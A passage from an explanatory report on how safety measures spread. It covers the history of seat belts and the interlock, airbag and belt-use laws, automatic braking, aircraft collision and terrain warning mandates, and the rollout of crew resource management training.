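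The lag before first use may therefore have shrunk a good deal while the lag before widespread use has barely changed. Averages across countries mostly measure the lag before first use, so a forecaster who relies on them will underestimate how long adoption takes when owners must replace old equipment before the new technique can protect anyone.

### Forecasting before take-off

Once a feature is spreading through new cars, projections of its share of the fleet hold up fairly well. In 2019 IIHS expected front automatic braking to rise from about 5 percent of vehicles in 2018 to 24 percent in 2023, and the later estimate for 2023 was 28 percent. In 2018 the trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that the feature was projected to reach 95 percent of vehicles in 2045, and the 2024 update gave the same year. Earlier projections changed more. The projected date for electronic stability control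 was 2029 in the 2012 projection and is now 2034. IIHS found that small changes in scrapping rates made little difference to its results, so longer-lasting cars may not explain the change.

Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering wheel, were standard on 15 percent of new model lines in 2015. The share fell until 2020 and was back at 15 percent by 2023. The Institute suggests that ordinary headlights had become good enough to earn top ratings without the feature. The Institute's adoption curve is built to rise toward 100 percent, so it cannot represent a feature that a good alternative has made unnecessary.

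The underlying difficulty is that every S-curve looks much the same at the bottom. Suppose 1 percent of firms use a technique today. Two logistic curves could describe what follows, one on its way to all firms and the other to a ceiling of 20 percent:

| Year | Ceiling of 100%, *r* = 0.40 | Ceiling of 20%, *r* = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
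| 10 | 36% | 16% |

No survey of firms would be accurate enough to tell the curves apart in the first three years. The Bass model is also hard to fit that early, because *q* describes imitation, which has barely begun. Typical values of *p* and *q* from past products help only if the new technique takes off, because researchers mostly estimated them from products that did. In Los Molinas, 11 of 200 families began boiling their water after two years of visits. A forecaster who fitted a typical curve to that 5.5 percent would have expected more than half the village to be boiling water within another decade.

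## Seat belts and the gap between fitting a device and using it

By the early 1980s most cars on American roads had seat belts, but only about one in seven front-seat occupants wore one, so the slow replacement of old cars cannot explain the low use. Carmakers took 19 years to go from the first factory belts to belts in every new car, and it took more than 20 years after that for half of Americans to wear them.

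| Year | Getting belts into cars | Getting people to wear them |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Nash puts belts in 40,000 cars | A year later, people have used about 1,000 of the belts |
| 1956 | Ford promotes belts as an option | |
| 1959 | Volvo introduces the three-point belt | |
| 1964 | US carmakers make front belts standard | |
| 1968 | A federal rule requires belts in all new cars | |
| 1983 | | 14% of front-seat occupants wear them |
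| 1984 | | New York passes the first state law requiring use |
| 1992 | | 62% wear them |
| 2025 | | 91.3% wear them |

Observers collect these percentages by watching passing cars. Kidd's *Seat belts*, a summary for IIHS, dates the 14 percent figure to 1983, while the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) dates it to 1984. The early surveys covered 19 cities. The latest figure comes from a national sample and was published in *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars.

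### From option to requirement

When Nash, an American carmaker, first installed seat belts, the case for them rested mainly on aircraft crashes. In 1954, Cornell University researchers who had studied car crashes reported that being thrown out of the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although most people believed it would save them. In 1955, Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar cars that had none, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. It is therefore reasonable to date the proof that belts reduce injury to about 1955.

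*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford responded to this evidence in its 1956 models by making stronger door latches and a safer steering wheel standard and offering belts and a padded dashboard as options. Ford also spent a third of its advertising budget on safety. It reported that one buyer in seven ordered belts, more than it could supply. By comparison, only 4 percent of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. General Motors argued that belts might cause injuries, citing tests on dogs strapped into window washers' belts. According to critics, its executives also pressed Ford to drop the subject. By the summer of 1956 Ford had stopped mentioning safety in its advertisements, and the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell."

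Ronan disputes this. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, although General Motors had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own. One year's sales aren't enough to settle the question. Buyers also had good reasons not to buy belts in 1956, since a pair cost about $30 installed and two-thirds of the 39 brands that Consumers Union tested failed to meet minimum standards.

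Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years is less convincing. He bases it on Ford's belief that general adoption of belts would save 20,000 lives a year. The estimate assumes people would have worn them. After belts became compulsory equipment, observers found only 9 to 16 percent of drivers of 1968 to 1971 models wearing the lap belt alone, and 1 to 6 percent wearing lap and shoulder belts together. At 15 percent use, Ford's figure implies about 3,000 lives saved a year, even if every car had belts from the first day.

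In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced an improved design, the three-point belt, a single strap across the lap and chest that the wearer can fasten with one hand. American carmakers made front belts standard in 1964, in response to state laws, and the federal rule took effect on January 1, 1968. But the rule didn't specify a design, according to AAA Northeast, so many carmakers installed separate lap and shoulder belts. The federal standard did not require three-point belts in front seats until 1973.

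### Why belief did not produce use

A 1985 study for the carmakers found that 86 percent of Americans believed seat belts saved lives but only 41 percent used them, according to a newspaper report cited in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. The 41 percent is probably too high if it was self-reported. In a Gallup poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), 69 percent said they had buckled up on their last ride, but roadside observers counted only 62 percent four years later.

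A survey by the CDC, the federal public health agency, found that 75 percent of people who did not use belts knew that belts reduce the risk of injury. They said they were only going a short way (28 percent), found belts uncomfortable (23 percent) or feared being trapped (13 percent). Campaigns therefore had few people left to persuade that belts worked, and the advertising of the late 1960s and early 1970s had little effect.

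The main obstacle to seat belt use is how small the benefit looks on any one trip. External harm matters less, because a driver who skips the belt bears most of the harm himself. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 vehicle occupants died each year in a population of roughly 250 million. If people make a thousand car trips a year, that is a risk of about 1 in 7 million per trip. Belts cut the risk of death in a car by about 45 percent, so fastening one removes a risk of roughly 1 in 16 million. At $10 million per life, close to what US agencies use, that is worth about 60 cents for two seconds' work. Wearing a belt is worth the effort, but nobody can feel a risk that small, and drivers who leave it off get home safely almost every time.

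Seat belt use fell during the 1970s. Automotive Fleet reported in 1977 that surveys had found 25 percent of people wearing belts in 1974 and about 20 percent in 1977. The psychologist Paul Slovic stated his conclusion in the headline of a 1985 newspaper article, *Only new laws will spur seat-belt use*.

### The ignition interlock

Before any state passed such a law, NHTSA tried to solve the problem with engineering. It wanted passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people without their having to do anything. When these were delayed, it turned to the belts already in the cars.

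From January 1972, new cars without passive restraints had to have a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if a front occupant was unbelted. Nearly all carmakers chose the buzzer over passive restraints. Drivers silenced it by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in the belt. An IIHS study of privately owned cars found no significant effect on belt use.

NHTSA next required interlocks on 1974 models, starting August 15, 1973. The engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or latched the belt. This order was meant to stop drivers from getting around the system by knotting the belt or leaving it permanently buckled. According to The Detroit Bureau, carmakers had about six months to prepare. The Transportation Research Board found only one NHTSA study that had tested interlocks beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on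 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50 percent with a buzzer, and 56 percent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not statistically significant, and a third of the drivers said they would disconnect whichever system they had if it were in their own car.

At first the interlock more than doubled belt use. Observers at 138 sites found 59 percent of drivers of 1974 models wearing belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models. An NHTSA survey in 19 cities found 67 percent and 28 percent. But many owners learned to disconnect the interlock, and by 1977 only 29 percent of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, according to Automotive Fleet.

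The interlock infuriated motorists. Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar at Yale, says in Roos's *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (2020) that Congress received more letters about it than about President Nixon's removal of the Watergate prosecutor. Louis Wyman, a congressman from New Hampshire, introduced a bill to ban the requirement, and Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported that the House passed it overwhelmingly. The law of October 27, 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* reports that owners could also disable the interlocks they already had.

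Mother Jones (1977), a campaigning magazine, blamed the carmakers. It said they first let the interlock displace the airbag and then got Congress to get rid of the interlock, and it cited unnamed congressional staff who said that Ford wrote the amendment. Ford's role remains unproven, and Congress was receiving so many letters that it would probably have acted without lobbying.

The ban had lasting effects. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, and in 1976 it tested such reminders on 818 rental cars in Phoenix. Drivers wore lap and shoulder belts in 13.1 percent of the cars with the eight-second reminder and 12.8 percent of those with none. The agency kept the requirement anyway. A rule for longer warnings does not take effect until September 2028. Kidd describes an experiment with part-time belt users in which a warning that sounded for 100 seconds or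 more raised use by about a third. An interlock that limited the car to 15 miles an hour did no better. A persistent buzzer might therefore have achieved much of what the interlock was meant to do, with less intrusion, but Congress had barred NHTSA from requiring that too.

### The airbag rule, 1969 to 1984

The passive-restraint rule changed course with almost every administration.

| Year | Decision |
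|---|---|
| 1969 | The federal safety agency announces that it is considering a passive-restraint requirement |
| 1972 | NHTSA sets a 1975 deadline for passive restraints and allows interlocks until then |
| 1974 | Congress bans mandatory interlocks and gives itself 60 days to veto any passive-restraint rule |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman drops the requirement in favor of a demonstration program |
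| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it, starting with 1982 models |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the rescission as poorly reasoned |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole orders a phase-in from 1987 models, with an escape clause |

In those fifteen years the rule did not force carmakers to install a single passive restraint. The airbag, the device at the center of the dispute, was also less effective than the seat belts cars already had. The Transportation Research Board estimates that an airbag alone reduces deaths by about 10 percent, compared with 45 percent for a belt in a car. Supporters argued that airbags would protect the great majority of people, who did not wear belts.

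Dole's escape clause let carmakers avoid the requirement if, by April 1989, states with qualifying belt-use laws covered two-thirds of the population. Their cars already had belts, so carmakers had good reason to push for these laws. The industry founded Traffic Safety Now to press for them, and executives including Chrysler's Lee Iacocca lobbied state legislators. New York's law took effect on December 1, 1984, and by 1992 laws of some kind covered 93 percent of Americans. But many of them had low fines or weak enforcement and didn't meet Dole's criteria, so the carmakers still had to comply with the requirement.

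At first, automakers mostly chose automatic belts, which were cheaper than airbags. In the most popular design, a motor drew the shoulder belt into place along a rail, but occupants still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. Without it, they could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. The industry then switched to airbags, which Congress eventually required.

### What raised use

Observed seat belt use rose from 14 to 62 percent between 1984 and 1992, as the state laws came in. Some of these laws allow primary enforcement, which means an officer may stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Others allow only secondary enforcement, which means the officer must first have stopped the car for something else. Some legislators preferred secondary enforcement because they feared that police would use belt stops to harass minorities. Studies of states that later switched to primary enforcement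 found that minorities' share of tickets stayed the same or fell.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared changes in states that passed seat belt laws with changes in states that had not yet done so, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Laws with secondary enforcement raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, and laws with primary enforcement raised it by about 22. Because people also buckle up more when driving is dangerous, a simple comparison can make belts look harmful, so Cohen and Einav used the laws to isolate the effect of belts on deaths. They estimated that each extra percentage point of use saved about 136 lives a year, and that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000, compared with the government's figure of 5,536.

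Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported an early University of North Carolina estimate that deaths fell by 6.6 percent among front-seat occupants in 24 states with laws of either type.

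The evidence for secondary laws is weaker. Anderson and colleagues found a reduction of 3 to 4 percent with the original method, but almost none with a newer one that doesn't compare later adopters with states that already had laws. They also didn't find a clear further fall in deaths when states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. Cohen and Einav had expected a nationwide upgrade to save 500 to 1,200 lives a year, but the later data give that forecast little support.

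Penalties and publicity also matter. Kidd reports that raising fines from $25 to $100 was associated with a 6 to 7 percentage point rise in belt use. In 1993 North Carolina ran the first statewide "Click It or Ticket" campaign, which combined advertising with intensive policing, and drivers' belt use rose from 64 to 80 percent after three weeks of enforcement. The gap between states with and without primary enforcement has since narrowed, and in 2025 belt use was 91.9 percent and 88.7 percent respectively.

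### Whether belted drivers take more risks

Deaths fell less than expected from the rise in seat belt use. Use averaged about 30 percent in states without a law. If a primary law raised it to 52 percent, and the new wearers crashed as often as everyone else, deaths among car occupants should have fallen by about 11 percent.

One explanation is that the laws mostly got careful people to wear belts. Drivers who still refuse belts tend to speed more, drink more and crash more. In 2023, about half of the people aged 13 and over who died in passenger vehicles were unbelted, although more than 90 percent of front-seat occupants wore belts on an ordinary day.

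In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, which removes some of the benefit and shifts danger to other people. This effect is now called risk compensation. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths provide a test, because a driver's seat belt can affect pedestrians and cyclists only by changing how the driver behaves. If Peltzman was right, these deaths should rise when belt use rises.

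Some earlier studies found such a rise, but Cohen and Einav found no significant effect. Although they reproduced the earlier results, the rise disappeared once they allowed for people buckling up in response to danger. Anderson and colleagues also found no effect in their main analyses, but a few alternative versions did show one. For example, when they gave populous states more weight, upgrading to primary enforcement was associated with more deaths outside vehicles in three of four versions.

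Some compensation may therefore exist, but it would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 people outside vehicles died each year. A 5 percent fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 people a year, so deaths outside vehicles would have to rise by 35 percent to offset it. Any extra risk that belted drivers impose on themselves is already counted in the occupant deaths.

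### A voluntary route: automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking reached new American cars without a mandate. In March 2016, 20 carmakers accounting for nearly the whole US market agreed with NHTSA and IIHS to make it standard on almost all new light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA expected this to be three years faster than writing a rule. All 20 had met the commitment by the end of 2023, the slowest about a year late.

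The agreement fits a pattern that Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* described in 2017. NHTSA began in 1966 by trying to force carmakers to develop new safety technology. After defeats in court and in Congress, it moved toward voluntary agreements and toward rules that require what carmakers are already installing. Such rules meet little resistance but may add little, and Mashaw and Harfst think people may have died because NHTSA waited for the industry on airbags.

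The braking commitment had two advantages over Ford's 1956 campaign. Nearly every competitor made the same promise, so no company had to promote safety alone, and IIHS could test the cars and publish the results. Automatic braking also requires no action from the driver, so the share of cars using it stays close to the share fitted with it unless people switch it off.

The promised standard was modest, however, since a car could pass by slowing by 10 miles an hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles an hour. In April 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule. As issued, it requires new light vehicles from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had called the 62-mile-an-hour requirement practically impossible with available technology, and in January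 2025 it sued to overturn the rule.

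## How aircraft collision and terrain warnings became compulsory

Airlines have less freedom than drivers to leave a safety device unused, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can ground an aircraft that lacks required equipment. Most of the delay in aviation therefore came before the FAA required a device. The FAA required ground proximity warnings, which alert pilots who are about to fly into terrain, within a few years of their invention. Collision warnings took more than thirty years to become compulsory, although airliners kept colliding.

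### The search for a collision warning

In 1956 a study by the FAA's predecessor concluded that midair collisions would keep increasing unless most aircraft carried proximity warning devices. On June 30 that year, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The government responded by extending radar control of air traffic, according to an FAA history of two later collisions, in 1978 and 1986. The airlines began looking for a device that would work from inside the aircraft.

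They had not found one by 1969, when a collision in Indiana killed 83 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, then recommended collision avoidance equipment for all civil aircraft. In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, the board's current chair, Homendy (2026), calls this its first such recommendation. In 1971 witnesses asked two House subcommittees to make the equipment compulsory. The FAA replied that the equipment was not ready, and the proposal went no further.

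Between 1971 and 1975 the FAA tested three collision-avoidance designs, from Honeywell, McDonnell Douglas and RCA. The Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986) reports that David Israel, a leading researcher on the tests, told the agency's deputy head that none of them worked as delivered. He thought Honeywell's could be highly effective by 1983 or 1984 with further work, but he recommended a fourth approach, the beacon-based collision avoidance system (BCAS).

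The two approaches differed in what other aircraft had to carry. Honeywell's device could detect only aircraft fitted with the same device, so the FAA expected 190,000 aircraft to need it, at a cost of about $600 million. BCAS used transponders, the radio units that answer air traffic radar. Airliners, military aircraft and most private aircraft already had them, and the FAA estimated that BCAS would cost half as much.

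James Pope, an FAA official, accused the agency of sacrificing a better design to suit its long-range plans. The FAA dismissed him and later changed this to a disability retirement. A Department of Transportation inquiry found no mismanagement. If Israel's forecast was right, Honeywell's device could have begun protecting passengers about ten years before airlines finished installing the alternative. But the forecast assumed that private owners would buy it, at roughly $3,000 per aircraft. When the FAA later planned a simple warning system for light aircraft at $4,000 to $15,000, an executive of an aircraft owners' association said there was no demand for it.

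BCAS caused too much radio interference in crowded airspace, and fixing this required expensive ground equipment. The FAA was still working on the problem on September 25, 1978, when a Boeing 727 descending into San Diego hit a small Cessna and 144 people died. The airline crew had told controllers that they could see the Cessna, but then lost sight of it.

After the San Diego collision, the FAA started the programs that led to a new system, but set no date for installing it. In June 1981 its head, J. Lynn Helms, announced the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an improved BCAS that needed no ground equipment. The FAA expected airlines to adopt it voluntarily.

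### How TCAS works

TCAS sends radio signals that trigger the transponders of nearby aircraft. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and it reads the altitude from the reply if the transponder reports altitude. A computer then projects the two paths. About 40 seconds before a possible collision, it gives a traffic advisory so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. With about 25 seconds left, TCAS II, the version for airliners, tells them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate so one climbs while the other descends.

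The first airline to install TCAS got protection from almost every aircraft with a transponder, so it did not have the usual reason to wait for others to do the same. But the protection was limited when the other aircraft's transponder did not report altitude, as with the Piper in the collision that finally led to a mandate. TCAS II in the airliner could have shown the pilots that the Piper was near, but could not have told them whether to climb or descend. In 1988 the FAA therefore required altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports and above 10,000 feet.

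### Cerritos and the 1987 law

That collision happened on August 31, 1986, over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles. The Piper had strayed into controlled airspace and hit an Aeromexico DC-9, and 82 people died, including 15 on the ground. Nineteen days later the FAA announced that it intended to make TCAS compulsory. The NTSB had recommended in 1985 doing so once equipment was available.

By then TCAS was a prototype that had been tested for several years. Piedmont Airlines had carried an early version on scheduled flights in 1981 and 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots, and an industry committee had published performance standards in 1983. The airlines' trade association did not object to the mandate, and said its members had been planning to install TCAS anyway. A unit cost up to $100,000, compared with about $125 million for a Boeing 747. The pilots' union objected because it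 considered climb and descend instructions too limited, and it wanted the FAA to wait for a version that also gave turn instructions.

In a law of December 30, 1987, Congress gave the FAA 18 months to certify TCAS II and airlines another 30 months to install it in every aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, which set the deadline at December 30, 1991. This was almost ten years earlier than under the agency's 1981 plan, according to an estimate in the FAA's history. The law may have sped up adoption by less than that, since the airlines wanted the system and the FAA had forecast in the month after the Cerritos collision that it would enter service within two to five years.

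The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the rule that carried out the law, drew comments from 70 people and organizations. Half were worried about the tight timetable, and several asked for up to seven years. The FAA answered that the law left it no choice. In United Airlines' trial, two aircraft had received 68 instructions to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed over 2,066 flight hours, about one every 30 hours. United considered the system highly desirable but wanted changes to prevent unnecessary alerts.

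*TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, recommended installing the system early in 15 to 30 percent of the fleet, so that any problems would appear while they were still cheap to fix, rather than after airlines had equipped their whole fleets. Congress later extended the final deadline to the end of 1993, more than 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision. The law did not cover cargo aircraft because they have no passenger seats, and the FAA did not require collision avoidance systems in large ones until 2005.

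### Ground proximity warnings

Ground proximity warnings are meant to prevent a different kind of accident, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into terrain. They work without any equipment on other aircraft. In the late 1960s the engineer Don Bateman began work on a device that used the radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground below, and sounded an alarm if the ground was approaching dangerously fast. A few airlines were installing it voluntarily by the early 1970s.

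On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and struck a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The plane did not have Bateman's device. An ordinary altimeter horn sounded at 100 feet above the ground, about six seconds before impact, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*.

The FAA issued a rule requiring ground proximity warnings on large airliners that same month. Its later notices date the rule to December 18, while the FAA chronology quoted by Get the Flick (2007), an aviation blog, gives December 24. The pilots' union, ALPA, credits the crash investigation in *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), but investigators could not have finished in three weeks, and the FAA could hardly have written a technical rule in that time. When the FAA replaced the rule in 2000, it attributed the original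 to studies of earlier accidents and to NTSB recommendations. The crash may have hastened a rule that was nearly ready, but it probably did not cause it.

The device was not quite finished when it became compulsory. The deadline for installing it was December 1, 1975, but the airlines' trade association asked for more time, and the FAA set up a procedure for granting extensions. Early units gave so many false alarms that crews ignored them or lost time deciding whether to believe them. And because the altimeter measured only the distance to the ground directly below, the device gave little warning of a cliff ahead.

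In the mid-1990s Bateman's team solved that problem with an enhanced system, which compares the aircraft's satellite-derived position with a worldwide terrain map. On December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 with only the older system hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The NTSB asked the FAA to examine the enhanced system and, if it worked, to require it. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) recounts that studies for the FAA found the enhanced system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the accidents they examined. The FAA proposed a rule in August 1998 and issued it in March 2000, with a final deadline of March 2005.

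By 2006 no US-registered airplane equipped with the enhanced system had flown into terrain in this way. The longer record comes from AOPA's *Breaking the Chain*, an article from a pilots' association:

| Region | Large jets, 1965–1974 | Large jets, 1995–2002 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Western Europe | 1 terrain accident per 830,000 flights | 1 per 91 million | About 110 times |
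| Rest of the world | 1 per 1 million | 1 per 1.6 million | 1.6 times |

The enhanced system cannot explain most of the first row, because airlines were still installing it when the second period ended. The older warnings, better training and better air traffic control must explain much of it. The two rows differ partly because richer countries have more of all three. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) describes another study, which covered 156 terrain accidents in commercial flying from 1988 to 1994. It found that 75 percent of the aircraft had no ground proximity warning, more than a decade after the American rule.

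Warnings also work only if the crew responds to them correctly. In 2003 the first officer of a regional jet in Pennsylvania mistook a terrain warning for a low-speed alert, and the aircraft came within an estimated 85 feet of an antenna before a controller told the crew to climb. In 2010 a Polish government jet with the enhanced system crashed near Smolensk after its crew kept descending despite repeated warnings.

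### What accidents changed

An accident could quickly make a device compulsory once engineers had largely developed it. Some accidents also started or redirected the search for these devices, but they did not create them.

| Accident | State of the device at the time | Requirement | Time from accident to requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | No workable design | Law of December 1987 | 31.5 years |
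| San Diego, 1978 | Prototype that caused too much interference | Law of December 1987 | 9 years |
| Cerritos, 1986 | Prototype tested on airline flights | Law of December 1987 | 16 months |
| TWA 514, 1974 | In use at a few airlines | FAA rule of December 1974 | About 3 weeks |
| Cali, 1995 | Newly introduced | FAA rule of March 2000 | 4 years 3 months |

More deaths did not make collision warnings compulsory sooner. The collisions between 1956 and 1978 are a good test of this, because most histories mention only accidents that led to a change. The FAA's list of midair collisions includes five in the United States between 1960 and 1971 that each killed more than 25 people, and about 375 in total: New York in 1960, two in 1967, Indiana in 1969 and California in 1971. None led to a requirement for collision warnings on aircraft, because there was no device for the FAA to require.

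However, a technology can be unready partly because nobody pushed for it. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times blamed slow action by the FAA, airlines' reluctance to pay, and a White House and Congress that held back research money. All three would have delayed the device itself.

Regulators did not always require a warning device, even when a working one existed and a fatal accident had occurred. After a helicopter crash in the Gulf of Mexico killed ten people, the NTSB asked the FAA to extend the terrain-warning rule to helicopters. In 2006 the FAA decided to study whether existing equipment would give too many false alarms in helicopter flying. The wait has been longer for runway collision warnings. The deadliest accident in aviation history was a runway collision at Tenerife in 1977 that killed 583 people. In 2000 the NTSB recommended a system that would warn crews directly of such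 collisions, and Homendy (2023) listed that recommendation as still open.

Relying on accidents also makes the lag partly a matter of chance. The Office of Technology Assessment counted two midair collisions involving large airliners in US airspace in the previous 15 years. At that rate, the next such accident would come an average of 7.5 years after a device is ready, with about a one in four chance of it taking more than ten. A forecaster could estimate how long testing and rulemaking will take, but not when the next accident will happen.

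### ADS-B In after the 2025 collision

The most recent case is ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position. American rules require ADS-B Out, the transmitter, in most busy airspace, but not ADS-B In, the receiver that shows pilots the traffic around them. In 2008 the NTSB urged the FAA to require the receivers, but the FAA has not done so.

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but it does not give climb or descend instructions at low altitude. It alerted the crew 19.5 seconds before impact. NTSB modeling indicates that ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew, who received no warning, 48 seconds before.

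Cost seems a weak objection. Homendy told the Senate that a light aircraft needs only a tablet, a headset and a receiver costing a few hundred dollars, and that American Airlines had equipped more than 300 Airbus A321s. Certifying and installing cockpit displays across airline fleets will take longer. Industry representatives told senators to expect it to take several years, according to a summary by Citizen Portal.

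The harder dispute is over who must comply. The Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position and, as with TCAS, a receiver is less useful if other aircraft do not transmit. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which covered both military and commercial flights. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, and in February 2026 the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed under the House's fast-track procedure, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The NTSB refused to support the original version of the House's rival bill, the ALERT Act. In April the House passed a strengthened version, 396 to 10, that would require ADS-B In by December 31, 2031, according to DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026).

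On November 17, 2026, negotiators from both chambers of Congress announced an agreement in principle on civil aircraft, but not on military ones. Two days later, Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if the bill slipped into 2027 (Daleo, 2026, *Congress’ ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*). The military provisions were still unsettled in early December, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*.

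Congress has not passed a law in the 22 months since the collision, but this delay is not yet unusual, because it took 16 months to pass one after Cerritos. If the 2031 deadline does not change, the receivers will become compulsory 23 years after the NTSB first urged their use and almost seven years after the collision.

The FAA acted faster on a measure that required no new equipment. It has now barred controllers from relying only on pilots to see other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. After San Diego, the NTSB had asked the FAA to stop controllers in busy airspace from relying on pilots to see and avoid each other unless a pilot requested it, but the FAA declined in 1978.

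## How crew resource management spread between airlines

Crew resource management (CRM) is training that teaches airline crews to share information, question the captain when something looks wrong, and divide the work in an emergency. It needs no new equipment. U.S. airlines began teaching it within three years of the crash that prompted it, without proof that it prevented accidents, and researchers still have not isolated its effect on accidents.

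### The problem in the cockpit

In the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, a KLM captain started his takeoff in fog without clearance while a Pan Am jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the jet was off the runway. The captain, a senior instructor at the airline, said it was, and nobody in the cockpit questioned him further.

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. It then ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the crew said little about fuel during that hour. The NTSB blamed the captain for not monitoring his fuel. It added, in a report reprinted in AVweb's *Close-Up*, that the other crew members had either not realized how little was left or not made their concern clear to him.

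### From a workshop to a legal requirement

In 1979 the NTSB asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to teach captains participative management and other crew members assertiveness. The FAA sent out a bulletin that November, according to its *Accident Board Recommendations*, but the bulletin did not require airlines to provide the training.

NASA held a workshop for the industry in 1979. NASA researchers, who had been studying the causes of airline accidents, traced most of the human error in crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The workshop gave the training its name, originally "cockpit" resource management. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999), the main history of what followed, reports that many of the airlines at the workshop left committed to developing courses.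 It counts United's, in 1981, as the first comprehensive program in the United States. KLM had introduced human factors training in the late 1970s, and USAir dates its program to 1979, according to Sellards in *Cockpit Resource Management at USAir*. By May 1986, when NASA and the Air Force held a second workshop, many airlines had courses to report on.

Having a CRM course did not guarantee adequate training. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed and killed 156 people. Both pilots had taken CRM training, but it consisted of 3.5 hours of general ground school in 1983. The NTSB implied that adequate training might have prevented the accident, and in June 1988 it made a further recommendation on CRM. The idea spread partly because its supporters changed jobs. John Lauber, a former NASA psychologist who had helped edit the papers of the 1979 workshop, was a member of the NTSB by June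 1988, and Clayton Foushee, who had co-edited the papers of the 1986 workshop, moved from NASA to the FAA.

In 1989 the FAA published an advisory circular recommending crew resource management (CRM) training but not requiring it. The next year it offered airlines the Advanced Qualification Program, which let them design their own pilot training if they included CRM. The FAA's *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995) made CRM training compulsory for pilots from March 1998 and for flight attendants and dispatchers from March 1999. The rule covered the large airlines and many commuter carriers. The FAA estimated that 35 percent of the large airlines' pilots were already receiving CRM training through the voluntary program. The total share of pilots receiving it was probably higher, because some airlines taught it outside that program.

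The pilots' union supported the rule and wanted it as early as possible. Flight attendants' unions asked for deadlines a year sooner. Airlines objected mainly to a proposed minimum number of training hours, which United called a "bankrupt" way to judge training. The FAA dropped the minimum. The strongest resistance came from a trade association for smaller operators, which wanted the new training standards to stay voluntary for commuter aircraft with 10 to 19 seats.

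The FAA proposed a rule requiring crew resource management training at charter and air taxi companies in 2009 and issued it in the Federal Register (2011), with a deadline of March 2013. That deadline came 34 years after the NTSB's first recommendation, compared with 19 years for the pilots of large airlines.

### What the courses taught

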